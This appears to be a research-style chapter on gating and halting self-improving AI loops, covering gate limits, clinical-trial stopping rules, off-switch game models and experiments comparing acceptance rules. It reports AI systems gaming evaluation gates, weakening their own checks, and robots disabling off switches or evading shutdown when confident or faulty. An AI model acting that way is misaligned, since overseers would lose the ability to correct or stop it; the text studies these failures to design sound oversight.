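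Moser and colleagues say that their mathematical tools are old and that their theorem for single candidates is close to a result Rice published in 1953. They describe the theorem as a worst-case result. It doesn't show that any existing gate is broken or that self-improvement must fail, and it doesn't estimate how often a proposer would produce such a candidate. The theorem is therefore not by itself a reason to halt a particular loop, though it does give operators a reason to limit what the proposer can learn about the gate.

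### What time limits restore and what they hide

Real tests have time limits, which make a guarantee possible again. Suppose the gate considers at most B candidates, allows a fixed time for producing each one, runs each for at most T steps, and counts a correct answer only if it arrives within those T steps. The gate can then test every candidate and pick the first whose time-limited score beats the incumbent's. This procedure always finishes and never picks a candidate that doesn't beat the incumbent on that score. If the proposer delivers every candidate in time, the procedure also finds an improvement whenever the batch contains one.

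The self-referring candidate no longer works. To compute the gate's output, it would have to run the whole gate, which uses up to T steps on each candidate. It can't do that within its own T steps, so it scores 0.

However, the guarantee covers only the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which that score rises every round while the true score falls. Suppose a test has 200 tasks, and the incumbent solves all of them but always too slowly to count. Its time-limited score is 0 and its true score is 200. Each new candidate turns two slow correct answers into one fast correct answer and one wrong answer. The time-limited score rises by 1 and the true score falls by 1, so a gate that checks only the time-limited score accepts the change. After 100 rounds, the time-limited score has risen from 0 to 100 and the true score has fallen from 200 to 100. This can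 happen even if the proposer has no information about the gate.

Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the test from time to time with a longer limit. In the example, a long enough test would reveal the loss after the first round. This suggests halting the loop if the score on the longer test falls while the gate's score rises. It is still unknown how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests. A longer test reveals only the losses that a time limit hides, so it wouldn't show that customers had stopped writing because they gave up.

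### Limits on what the loop can become

A loop can also make a system too flexible for its test data to evaluate. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) measure a learning system's capacity by the VC dimension of the family of predictors it can choose from. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples for which the family can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. If it is at least 200, the family can match any answers, even random ones, on some set of 200 examples. A perfect score on those examples is then no evidence that the system will do well on new ones.

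One example is a program that classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 adjustable numbers, and the program's VC dimension is also d + 1. If the loop raises the degree by one whenever this improves the fit to the data at hand, each step looks like an improvement, but after enough rounds the polynomial reaches degree 199 and can fit any answers on 200 points.

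The theorem concerns the family of all predictors that the loop could ever reach under its own acceptance rule. Enough data can guarantee a nearly best predictor from that family, whatever distribution the data come from, if and only if the family's VC dimension is finite. To keep the guarantee, Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose a gate with two conditions:

- The candidate must belong to a family, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K.
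- Its measured error must be lower than the incumbent's by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is the smallest true gain worth having and ε allows for chance.

For n test examples and an error probability δ, the allowance ε is of order √((K + ln(1/δ))/n). With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least τ. The gate can reuse the same test examples every round because ε covers the whole family simultaneously.

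This also limits how many changes the gate can accept. If the support agent fails on 30% of tasks and τ is 2 points, its true error reaches zero after at most 15 accepted changes. A sixteenth acceptance would mean that the test sample was unusually misleading or that one of the conditions had failed, so it would be a good reason to halt the loop.

The rule is very demanding in practice. With K = 10, δ = 5% and 200 test tasks, ε is about 25 points if the unspecified constant in the formula is 1, so a candidate would need a measured gain of more than 50 points. The finite-capacity condition, however, can be too easy to meet. A page of at most 5,000 characters drawn from 100 symbols has a finite number of versions, so its capacity is also finite if the underlying model is fixed and always answers the same message in the same way. But the general upper limit on that capacity is about 33,000,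 which is far too large for 200 tasks to support any useful guarantee.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that large neural networks often do well on new data despite their high capacity. A loop with unlimited capacity loses a worst-case guarantee, but it won't necessarily get worse. The theorem also assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Finding a usable capacity measure for agents that change several components at once is an open problem.

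The guarantee also requires that the loop cannot weaken the two conditions. If it can, it may favor a change that relaxes the gate, because that lets more high-scoring candidates through. An operator can keep the gate fixed, enforce it from outside the loop, or require every change to the gate to pass a second gate. The second gate needs protection too, and Wang, Dorchen and Jin do not claim to have solved this regress.

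New permissions can raise the score without changing the gate. Lu tested a program-repair agent on small logic programs. Feedback about failed attempts reduced the average number of checks from 1,094 to about 10, but the agent could solve the same 2,187 tasks with or without it. In a separate comparison, letting the agent edit all seven operators in a program instead of four raised the number of solvable tasks from 81 to 2,187. Similarly, the support agent gains no new powers by using its existing tools better, but it does if it is allowed to issue large refunds. If a loop can grant such powers, its old tests may not cover what the agent can now do, and the operator should halt the loop until the tests cover it.

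### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers often decide before a trial begins what results would justify ending it early. They compare a new treatment with a placebo or the usual treatment, and may check the results several times before the planned end. Each check increases the risk of mistaking a chance difference for a real effect.

The University of Washington's lecture notes *Interim Monitoring* (2023) show how much repeated looks at the data raise the false-alarm rate. Suppose the treatment does nothing, and the researchers stop as soon as a test at the 5% level finds a difference. With one look, the false-alarm rate is 5%. With two equally spaced looks it is 8.3%, with five it is 14.2%, and with twenty it is 24.8%. If the looks never end, a false alarm is certain. The rate for five looks is lower than the 22.6% (1 − 0.95⁵) that five independent tests would give, because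 each look includes the patients from earlier looks, so the results tend to agree.

The O'Brien–Fleming method keeps the total at 5% by demanding much stronger evidence at the early looks. It uses the z-score, which is the observed difference divided by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance. For five equally spaced looks, the boundary at look i is 4.562/√i:

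| Look | Share of planned data | z-score needed to stop | Chance that an ineffective treatment reaches it at that look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.562 | 0.00025% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.226 | 0.06% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.634 | 0.42% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.281 | 1.13% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.040 | 2.07% |

Because the looks overlap, the chance of reaching any of these boundaries is 2.5%. Matching boundaries in the other direction bring the total to 5%. The final boundary is close to 1.96, the value for a trial with a single look, so the early looks make the final test only slightly stricter. Pocock's method, which Pocock himself recommends against, uses 2.413 at all five looks. This makes early stopping easier, but a trial that runs to the end then needs a clearer result.

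### Harm, benefit and futility

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows why a trial needs a stopping rule for harm. It tested whether using drugs to suppress frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent sudden death. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of one of the drugs, the researchers assigned 755 patients to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo. They ended this part of the trial after an average follow-up of 10 months because the risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs as on the placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The risk of death from an abnormal heart rhythm was 3.6 times as high.

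*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that the drugs did suppress the extra beats. An acceptance gate that counted only extra beats would have approved them. The 1989 interim analysis revealed the harm because the researchers also counted deaths. A follow-up trial of a third drug, ethmozine, ended in 1992, again because more patients died on the drug. The equivalent for an improvement loop is a separate record of serious outcomes, with a limit that halts the loop however well the candidates score. Halting can require less evidence than accepting a candidate if a mistaken halt does little harm compared with letting real harm continue.

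Researchers may also stop a trial because the treatment is clearly working, so that patients outside the trial can get it sooner. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a Brazilian trial of a procedure that removes blood clots from stroke patients. The plan allowed the researchers to stop at the first look if the p-value was below 0.0125. After 174 of 690 planned patients had completed follow-up, the p-value was 0.004 and the researchers stopped enrolment. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary for the first of four looks requires a p-value of about 0.00003, so the trial would have continued under that rule. When the researchers included all 221 patients already enrolled, the estimated benefit hardly changed.

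On average, though, trials that stop early for benefit overstate the relative benefit by about 30%, according to *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial*, the plan for a review of such trials. *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* explains that this happens because results fluctuate as data accumulate, and a stopping rule tends to end the trial when chance has pushed the result upward.

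Trials with stopping rules can still give a reliable estimate when taken together, despite the 30% figure, because those that could have stopped early but continued are less likely to have had lucky early results. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* cites an analysis which found that combining these with the trials that did stop early gives an "essentially unbiased" estimate. But a company that halts its loop on the first night the score reaches 90% has only the one lucky result, and should retest that version on fresh tasks before believing the figure.

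A trial stops for futility when it is unlikely to show a benefit even if it continues. Researchers estimate the chance of a significant final result from the data so far and an assumption about the remaining patients. They commonly consider the trial futile if this chance is below a cutoff of 10% to 20%. Ciolino and colleagues give the example of SHINE, a trial of intensive blood-sugar control after a stroke, which stopped after enrolling 1,151 of 1,400 planned patients. Good outcomes occurred in 20.5% of patients under intensive control and 21.6% under standard control.

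A loop could use a similar rule. In the model of Wu and colleagues, at the fortieth attempt, a gate with a shrinking error budget accepts a better candidate only 1.0% of the time. Even if the next ten candidates are all just as good, the gate has a less than 10% chance of accepting any of them. An operator who chose 10% as the futility limit would halt the loop at that point.

The operator also has to decide beforehand whether anyone may overrule a futility rule. Stata's manual *Introduction to group sequential designs* explains that a binding rule lets researchers set slightly easier boundaries for declaring a benefit, because the rule stops some trials that would have ended in false alarms. If they then continue a trial despite the rule, the false-alarm rate can exceed its limit. A non-binding rule, such as SHINE's, avoids that risk but needs a slightly larger trial.

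### The monitoring committee

An independent committee, often called a data and safety monitoring board, usually reviews the interim results. The University of Washington notes describe a group of three to nine outside experts, including doctors, one or two statisticians and an ethicist. The committee sees the accumulating results but the study team does not, so the team can't change how it runs the study in response to them. The committee also reviews recruitment, missing data and unexpected medical events, and typically meets once or twice a year.

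The committee advises the trial's sponsor, which almost always follows the advice but makes the final decision, so the committee cannot halt the trial on its own. Ciolino and colleagues recommend that the committee treat statistical boundaries as guidelines and consider them alongside everything else known about the trial. A small excess of deaths that falls short of a boundary may still justify stopping if the deaths have a plausible common cause.

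If nobody decides, the trial continues. That may be acceptable when patients join slowly and results take months. But a loop that proposes a rewrite every night can produce about 180 candidates between meetings six months apart.

### Where the comparison fails

A trial compares the same treatments throughout, but a loop tests a different candidate each time and may replace the incumbent between tests. O'Brien–Fleming boundaries depend on repeated looks at one comparison and a planned last look. They can help a gate that checks one candidate several times as data arrive. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, a study of comparisons between two versions of a product, found that four unadjusted looks raised the false alarm rate from 5% to about 11%. O'Brien–Fleming boundaries kept the rate close to 5%. With one interim look, they raised the maximum sample from 500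 to between 502 and 519. Zhou, Kroehl and colleagues, in *An automated platform trial framework for A/B testing*, recommend the same boundaries for an automated series of these comparisons. Boundaries within each comparison do not limit the total error over an endless series, so a loop still needs an error budget for its whole life.

Unlike a disease, a proposer that receives feedback may also adapt to the stopping rule, because it can learn which changes pass the gate and perhaps which ones trigger a halt. A harm limit that worked for the first 40 candidates may miss harm from the next 40.

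When the CAST researchers stopped testing two of the drugs, they also ended the drugs' use in the trial, but a loop halted for harm usually needs a rollback or a shutdown as well. A loop can do a lot of damage between committee meetings, so its harm limit should trigger those steps automatically. The committee should then decide whether the loop may restart.

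## Formal models of who should hold the power to stop

An order to halt helps only if the system obeys it and the person giving it has information the system lacks. Computer scientists have studied when a system built to serve people would have reason to obey. Economists had already studied the related problems of how many people should have to approve a project and when to delay an irreversible act.

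### Why an unsure system would let itself be stopped

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a robot and a human. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering an action worth an unknown amount U to her. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by proposing the action and waiting for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

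Suppose the support agent is considering refunds for everyone whose parcel came late last week. It puts a probability of 0.6 on the refunds being worth +10 to the company and 0.4 on their being worth −20.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Switch off | | 0 |
| Defer to a manager who is always right | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a manager who errs a fifth of the time | 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 | 3.2 |

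The general argument is short. A faultless human allows the action when U is at least zero and otherwise stops it, so deferring yields U or 0, whichever is larger. The average of the larger of two numbers is never below the larger of their averages, so deferring does at least as well as acting or switching off. The gain over the better of those two is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) = min( E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)] )

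In the example, this is the smaller of 6, the benefit the agent would give up by switching itself off, and 8, the harm it would risk by acting. Both numbers are above zero whenever the agent thinks the action could be either beneficial or harmful.

The agent gains from deferring because the human's choice carries information about U. If she approved half of all proposals at random, deferring would be worth −1, and the agent would do better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a human to lightning striking the robot.

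The gain from deferring disappears when the system is certain. An agent sure that the refunds are worth +10 gets 10 by acting, 10 by deferring to the faultless manager and 8 by deferring to the one who errs a fifth of the time, so it has a reason to bypass the second manager. Even at 95% confidence, acting is worth 8.5, and deferring is better only if the manager errs less than about 9.5% of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a later version of the model, where a robot overseen by an imperfect human will disable the switch unless the robot is uncertain.

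Designers can't solve this by making the system as uncertain as possible. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Adding uncertainty beyond that makes it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### What the critics found

The result is sensitive to small human errors. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel. It thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to its owner, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, while asking a faultless owner and following her answer has an expected value of 40.5. If her answer misstates her wishes more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking. It would lose nothing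 by hearing her answer and then deciding for itself, but with an error rate of 2% it would book the hotel whatever she said.

One reply is that a system should disobey when the human is probably mistaken. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, prove that if a human sometimes errs and the robot's model of her is right, the robot can do better by working out her preferences from her orders than by following every order. They add that such models will almost certainly be wrong, so for now robots should err on the side of obedience. Neth accepts that disobedience can be reasonable if the robot starts from reasonable beliefs. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to specify what people want, and specifying the right starting beliefs is presumably just as hard.

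*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of a robot with a possible programming error. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot value the −50 outcome at +54. A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders, because it values either outcome at more than 1. The result is therefore −50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average by 2.5 and makes it negative. Adding an off switch doesn't change this if the robot decides whether to obey it.

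If the programmers hard-code obedience to the switch, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that does something else. She then gets 1 from the 90% that work and 0 from the rest, or 0.9 on average. But if a faulty robot can avoid giving her a chance to press the switch, the average is negative again.

Milli and colleagues proposed a check for faulty models. The robot follows orders for a trial period, and if its model predicts those orders badly, it obeys from then on. Carey gives the counterexample of a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. It predicts every order correctly, passes the check and then always takes the bad action. He recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is faulty. In an improvement loop, such a module belongs in the protected layer with the acceptance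 gate, where no candidate can rewrite it.

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, claims a complete formal solution that doesn't rely on the system being unsure. The solution ranks deference and keeping the switch usable strictly above the task reward. This removes the incentive to disobey for better results, but programmers still have to implement the ranking correctly.

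### When neither side knows everything

The original game assumes that the human knows what the action is worth. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a user wants to delete some files and knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Her assistant knows only whether the deletion program is of the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely:

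| | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks and can't tell the user which program it has, the user's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0. The average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new one, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, so always deferring can be a mistake even when the human is faultless.

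Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can decide alone without loss. The same holds if one side can tell the other everything it has seen. Partial improvements have less predictable effects. For example, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less.

Most improvement loops run for many rounds, which creates another problem if the operator can't reject a change without ordering a shutdown. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a robot with 100 rounds and two possible actions. The human can only approve an action or order a shutdown. If she orders a shutdown because she rejects the first action, the robot does better to stay on and propose the second. The remedy is a third answer, "wait", which rejects the action without shutting the robot down. An improvement loop likewise needs separate signals for a no-op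 decision and a halt, so that a rejected candidate isn't treated as an order to halt, or the reverse.

Asking also takes people's time. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) describes a case where asking about every proposal is worse than asking only about the ones that may need correction. When the system asks about everything, the human can no longer tell from being asked which proposals are doubtful. She then either approves them all, which wastes the effort of asking, or stops good ones along with the bad.

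These models also leave out the possibility that the manager doesn't answer. Suppose the faultless manager in the refund example replies in time with probability r. If silence counts as refusal, asking is worth 6r. If silence counts as approval, asking is worth 6r − 2(1 − r), which is less unless she is certain to reply. For the agent that is 95% confident, approval is the better default, since acting without an answer is worth 8.5 and refusing is worth 0. If the system's estimates are right, the better default is whatever it would do with nobody to ask. But Carey's faulty robot would also be confident, so an operator who doubts the estimates has reason to treat silence as refusal.

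### One veto or one approval

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) models people who make mistakes when they judge projects. It compares a hierarchy, in which a project needs approval at every level, with a polyarchy, in which any one of several decision makers can adopt it.

Suppose three reviewers judge each change independently. Each passes a good change with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.2.

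| Rule | Good changes that pass | Bad changes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 90% | 20% |
| Any one of three can veto | 0.9³ = 72.9% | 0.2³ = 0.8% |
| Two of three must approve | 97.2% | 10.4% |
| Any one of three can approve | 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9% | 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% |

No rule is best for every loop. If good and bad changes are equally common, giving everyone a veto works better than a majority vote once the harm from a bad change exceeds about 2.5 times the benefit of a good one. If nine in ten candidate changes are bad, the veto is better even when the harm is only 0.3 times the benefit. OpenAI's proposal to let each senior reviewer veto a run therefore makes most sense if the harm from a bad run could far exceed the benefit of a good one.

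Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extend the comparison to committees and include the cost of evaluation. If reviewers work one after another and each has a veto, the first refusal ends the process, so a bad change takes 1.24 reviews on average and a good one 2.71. If any one reviewer can approve a change, a bad one takes 2.44 reviews on average and a good one 1.11. A nightly loop that produces mostly bad candidates therefore needs fewer reviews under the veto.

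More reviewers can reduce both kinds of error, but only up to a point. Sah (1991) discusses a well-known theorem on building reliable systems from unreliable parts. Under the theorem, complete reliability requires an infinite number of parts, which to an economist means an infinite cost.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

The 0.8% figure assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent. Three reviewers who read the same faulty test report may all pass the same bad change. Suppose that half the time they rely entirely on the same report and all give the same answer, and that each reviewer passes 20% of bad changes either way. Under the veto rule, the share of bad changes that pass is then 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.8% = 10.4%, which is 13 times as high. If they always rely on the same report, the share is 20%, the same as with one reviewer.

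Shared information has the opposite effect when any one reviewer can approve. The share of bad changes that pass falls from 48.8% to 34.4% if reviewers copy the same report half the time, and to 20% if they always do. The two rules produce more similar results as the reviewers' errors become more correlated, so changing the rule matters less than giving the reviewers different evidence. One could read failed conversations, another could check refunds and a third could run new test tasks.

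Shared incentives can also make each reviewer less accurate. If all three receive a bonus when a release ships on time, each might pass half the bad changes instead of a fifth. Even if their errors stay independent, 12.5% of bad changes then pass under the veto rule. If instead two reviewers approve everything and the third is unaffected, the veto still blocks 80% of bad changes, but under the other rule a single reviewer who approves everything lets every bad change through. Under the veto, however, one reviewer who always refuses can block every improvement. Clinical trials address the incentive problem by giving interim results to outside experts.

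### Waiting when an act cannot be undone

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies decisions such as whether to develop wild land. A government that preserves a valley this year can still build on it next year, but it can't restore the valley after building. If it will learn more about the valley's value in the meantime, preservation has an extra benefit, because the government can still act on what it learns.

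Suppose a loop proposes to delete the company's old order records so that the support agent finds recent orders faster. Deletion is worth 3 this quarter. After that, it is worth 10 if nobody needs the records (probability 0.6) and −20 if an auditor demands them (probability 0.4). The company will know which case it is in by next quarter.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Delete now | 3 + 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = 1 |
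| Never delete | 0 |
| Wait a quarter, then delete only if nobody needs the records | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

A gate that compares only the first two rows approves the deletion, although waiting is worth six times as much. The numbers are close to those in the refund example because both follow the same reasoning, in which the company waits for information and acts only if the news is good.

Economists measure this benefit in two ways. The quasi-option value, which comes from Arrow and Fisher's work, is the value of learning if one preserves (Traeger, 2014, *On option values in environmental and resource economics*). In the example it is 6, because a company that waited but learned nothing would expect deletion to be worth −2 and would never delete. The other measure, from the theory of investment, is the net value of waiting, which here is 6 − 1 = 5, the amount the company loses by deleting at once.

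The conclusion changes if the company can undo the deletion. If it can restore the records from a backup at a cost c, then deleting now and restoring them only when an auditor asks has an expected value of 3 + 6 − 0.4c, which is better than waiting as long as c is below 7.5. A complete, low-cost rollback is therefore a reason to try a change sooner, but it has to reverse the change's effects as well as restore the software.

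### What delay costs

The argument for waiting leaves out the losses that delay causes. The OECD, an international economic organisation, notes that policy and investment costs can be irreversible too. Its example is a country that builds boats to exploit a fishery and can't easily use them for anything else. Spending can therefore lock people in, just as environmental damage can, so acting is not always the irreversible choice.

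The same is true of a loop. Suppose the proposed change fixes a fault that causes the support agent to reveal customers' addresses. Each day of delay exposes more addresses, and no later fix can make them private again. If waiting a quarter in the deletion example also caused an unrecoverable loss of more than 5, acting at once would be better. A rule that treats every no-op decision as the safe choice would get such cases wrong.

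Waiting also helps only if it produces information. If the company would know no more next quarter than it does today, deleting now, at 1, is the best choice in the table. Sometimes only a trial produces the information. If the company had to delete a tenth of the records to learn what it needs, the trial would be worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.5, assuming that gains and losses are proportional to the number of records deleted. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need changing when a decision maker can choose any level of development between none and all.

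This gives a more specific rule than "when in doubt, do nothing" for cases where the person doesn't decide in time. The system should treat silence as refusal when the act is irreversible, delay does little harm and more information is coming. When delay does permanent harm, somebody should decide in advance what the system may do without an answer.

### Separate rights to stop and to restart

A right to halt a loop works like a veto over its continuing. If any one of three people can halt it, the loop keeps running only while all three are satisfied. With the reviewers' error rates from the earlier example, only 0.8% of faulty loops survive a review, but 27.1% of sound ones are halted by mistake. What happens next depends on who may restart them. Suppose the three people review every halted loop again, with fresh evidence and the same error rates:

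| Who must agree to a restart | Sound loops running afterwards | Faulty loops running afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may restart a loop | 72.9% | 0.8% |
| All three | 92.7% | 1.6% |
| Two of three | 99.2% | 11.1% |
| Any one | almost 100% | 49.2% |

If any one person can also restart the loop, almost half of the faulty loops end up running. Requiring all three people to agree to a restart keeps most of the protection and still restarts most of the sound loops. This is the main argument for letting one person stop a loop but requiring several to restart it.

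The second review has to use new evidence. If all three reviewers reread the same report and give the same answers, no halted loop can satisfy the rule that all must agree, and sound loops stay halted permanently. A resumption criterion should therefore specify how many reviewers must agree and what new evidence they need, such as results on fresh test tasks.

Stopping and restarting also differ in how long they can wait. An engineer who sees wrong refunds going out at night may know less than the team that built the loop, but must decide whether to stop it before the team can explain. The restart can usually wait until the engineer has told the team what happened and the team has examined the loop. In Garber and colleagues' terms, one side can safely decide once each side has passed on everything it saw. The loop itself should not have the right to refuse a stop or to restart, because a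 fault in its goals would affect both decisions.

Giving everyone the right to stop the loop makes sense only if false alarms are rare or halts do little harm. With the error rates above, weekly reviews would halt a sound loop about once every four weeks. If each person's false-alarm rate were 1% instead of 10%, this would happen about once every 34 weeks. The case is also weaker when a halt does permanent harm, such as by blocking the repair that would keep customers' addresses private. The company could then let any one person block new permissions and risky changes but require two to block urgent repairs.

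If nobody decides whether to restart a halted loop, it should normally stay halted, since an automatic restart would let a faulty loop run again just because its reviewers were busy. But sound loops would stay halted too. Giving reviewers a deadline to decide limits the time sound loops spend halted without requiring an automatic restart.

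## Experiments that compare acceptance rules

The error rates in the examples so far were assumptions. Researchers have measured how often different gates accept bad changes by running the same kind of loop under several acceptance rules.

### A problem small enough to check every answer

Wu and colleagues tested their gate on a problem where they could calculate every candidate's true performance. A program estimates the area under a curve by dividing the area into strips, and the loop changes the number of strips. There are 36 curves and seven settings, from 8 to 64 strips. A setting's true score is the share of curves whose area it estimates to within a chosen tolerance. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs for each combination of gate and tolerance, with each run starting at 16 strips and lasting 40 rounds.

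The loosest gate adopts any candidate that beats the incumbent on eight randomly drawn curves. Two stricter gates use the same eight draws as a screen and then compare the two versions on up to 1,024 more. One of them tests each candidate at the 5% level, while the other spreads a 5% error budget over the whole run. A fourth gate refuses everything. With an allowed error of 0.001, the results were:

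| Gate | Runs that adopted a non-improving change | Average final score | Paired tests per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| 5% per candidate | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| 5% over the whole run | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Refuse everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Every run counted in the 76.5% included at least one change that lowered the true score. But the screening-only gate finished only 2 points behind the strict ones, while refusing every change lost 30 points. Bad changes did little lasting damage here partly because the loop moves among the same seven settings, so a later candidate can undo an earlier mistake.

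With a stricter tolerance of 0.0001, even the screening-only gate made no false acceptances. All three gates that adopted changes reached 61.0%, so the gate with the lifetime budget gained nothing from running more than three times as many tests as the screening-only gate.

A second set of simulations used invented candidates with known effects. In half of the settings, 45% of candidates helped, 30% did nothing and 25% did harm. Testing each candidate at the 5% level led to the adoption of a non-improving change in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs, and the lifetime budget cut this to at most 0.2%. But almost all the errors the budget prevented were changes with no effect. Even with the looser 5% rule, at most one run in 2,000 adopted a harmful change.

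The lifetime budget also led to more missed improvements and a lower final score in all four settings. Where the largest possible gain was small, the gate accepted about one improvement in every three runs, compared with 1.3 per run under the looser rule. Part of this loss came from the choice of test, which was poorly suited to detecting small gains.

### Agents that edit their own instructions

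Gao and colleagues compared five gates on language-model agents, using two models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash) and three benchmarks: HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several Wikipedia articles; DROP, a reading test; and APPS, a set of programming problems. They ran each loop for 30 rounds with each of five random seeds. In each round, a model wrote three candidates, a quick screen chose one, and the gate evaluated it on up to 40 tasks from a pool of 200. They measured real progress on another 300 tasks that no gate used.

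One rival gate came from *PACE* (2026), which limits the chance of error in each round but sets no limit for the whole run. Two others were versions of Wu and colleagues' gate with different statistical bounds. Averaged over the six combinations of benchmark and model, the results were:

| Gate | Accepted changes that were no better on the 300 tasks | Better candidates that the gate accepted | Final gain in points |
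|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.59% | 50.6% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8.4% | 22.4 |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 14.3% | 24.84 |
| Lifetime limit, Hoeffding bound | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 |
| Lifetime limit, Bernstein bound | 0% | 0% | 0 |

TRUST accepted only about one in seven of the better candidates, while the greedy gate accepted half of them. The two methods still finished close together because the greedy gate kept losing part of what it had gained. Its largest drop from an earlier peak in each run averaged 5.0 points, compared with less than 0.05 for TRUST.

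TRUST's lead of 1.2 points in final gain could easily be chance. It is about 1.3 standard errors if the runs are independent, and the greedy gate finished ahead in two of the six combinations. The evidence that TRUST progresses more steadily is much stronger.

The size of the gains is a poor guide to how much a working agent would improve, because Gao and colleagues deliberately planted faults in the starting agents. On HotpotQA, for example, the agent's instructions were to answer with the first article title it saw and ignore everything after it. Removing such an instruction produces a gain large enough for most gates to detect.

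The two gates with lifetime limits did badly largely because 40 tasks per round are too few for this kind of guarantee. Even though Gao and colleagues allowed these gates a 50% chance of error over the run, under the Hoeffding formula a candidate tested on 40 tasks needs a measured gain of more than 32 points in the first round and more than 52 in the thirtieth. With more data or a more sensitive test, the same limit would have allowed more changes.

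One run on the programming benchmark shows how a greedy gate can accept a harmful change. In round 17, a candidate told the agent to finish once its program would pass the first worked example. The candidate did better than the incumbent on four of the 40 tasks, worse on two and equally well on 34. The average score rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, so the gate accepted the change. On the 300 unseen problems, the score fell from 75.1% to 67.0%. In one of them, the agent had to count the days off in a Martian year, and its new program ignored incomplete weeks, which did not appear in the first example. Excluding ties, four or more wins out of six happen by chance 34% of the time, so SAGE's test would have refused the change.

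Reusing test tasks can be even more harmful. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues used the same 20 tasks to propose changes and to judge them. The average score on those tasks rose by as much as 24.4 points. On 100 new tasks, the average rose by 5.1 points after the first round but had fallen to 2.2 points below its starting level by round 10.

One accepted change saved the answer to a question about a Lady Gaga remix album as a note. The agent then retrieved the note for an unrelated question that also contained the word "album", and as a result read fewer source paragraphs. The change fixed the answer to the repeated question, but it worsened 13 answers on the new tasks and improved none.

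Wang, Xia and colleagues compared SAGE with the greedy gate on five benchmarks and four models, using the same optimiser to propose edits and equal budgets for both gates. They measured the regression rate, which is the share of previously solved tasks that an accepted edit breaks. SAGE had a lower rate than the greedy gate in 19 of the 20 combinations of benchmark and model, and the same rate in the other. With DeepSeek-V4, SAGE lowered the rate from 36.5% to zero on LiveMath, a mathematics benchmark, and from 42.8% to zero on OfficeQA, a benchmark of business tasks.

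A low regression rate is weak evidence by itself, because SAGE caps that rate directly and a gate that refused every edit would have a regression rate of zero. The final scores are more informative. SAGE scored higher in all 20 combinations, by 8.73 points on average. Comparing the versions task by task accounted for 6.20 of those points, and the significance test added the other 2.53.

The result tables have no error bars and omit the starting score and the number of accepted edits. It is therefore unclear how much of SAGE's lead came from adopting good edits and how much from rejecting harmful ones. Wang, Xia and colleagues also reused the validation tasks throughout each run, but their statistical guarantee covers only a single comparison.

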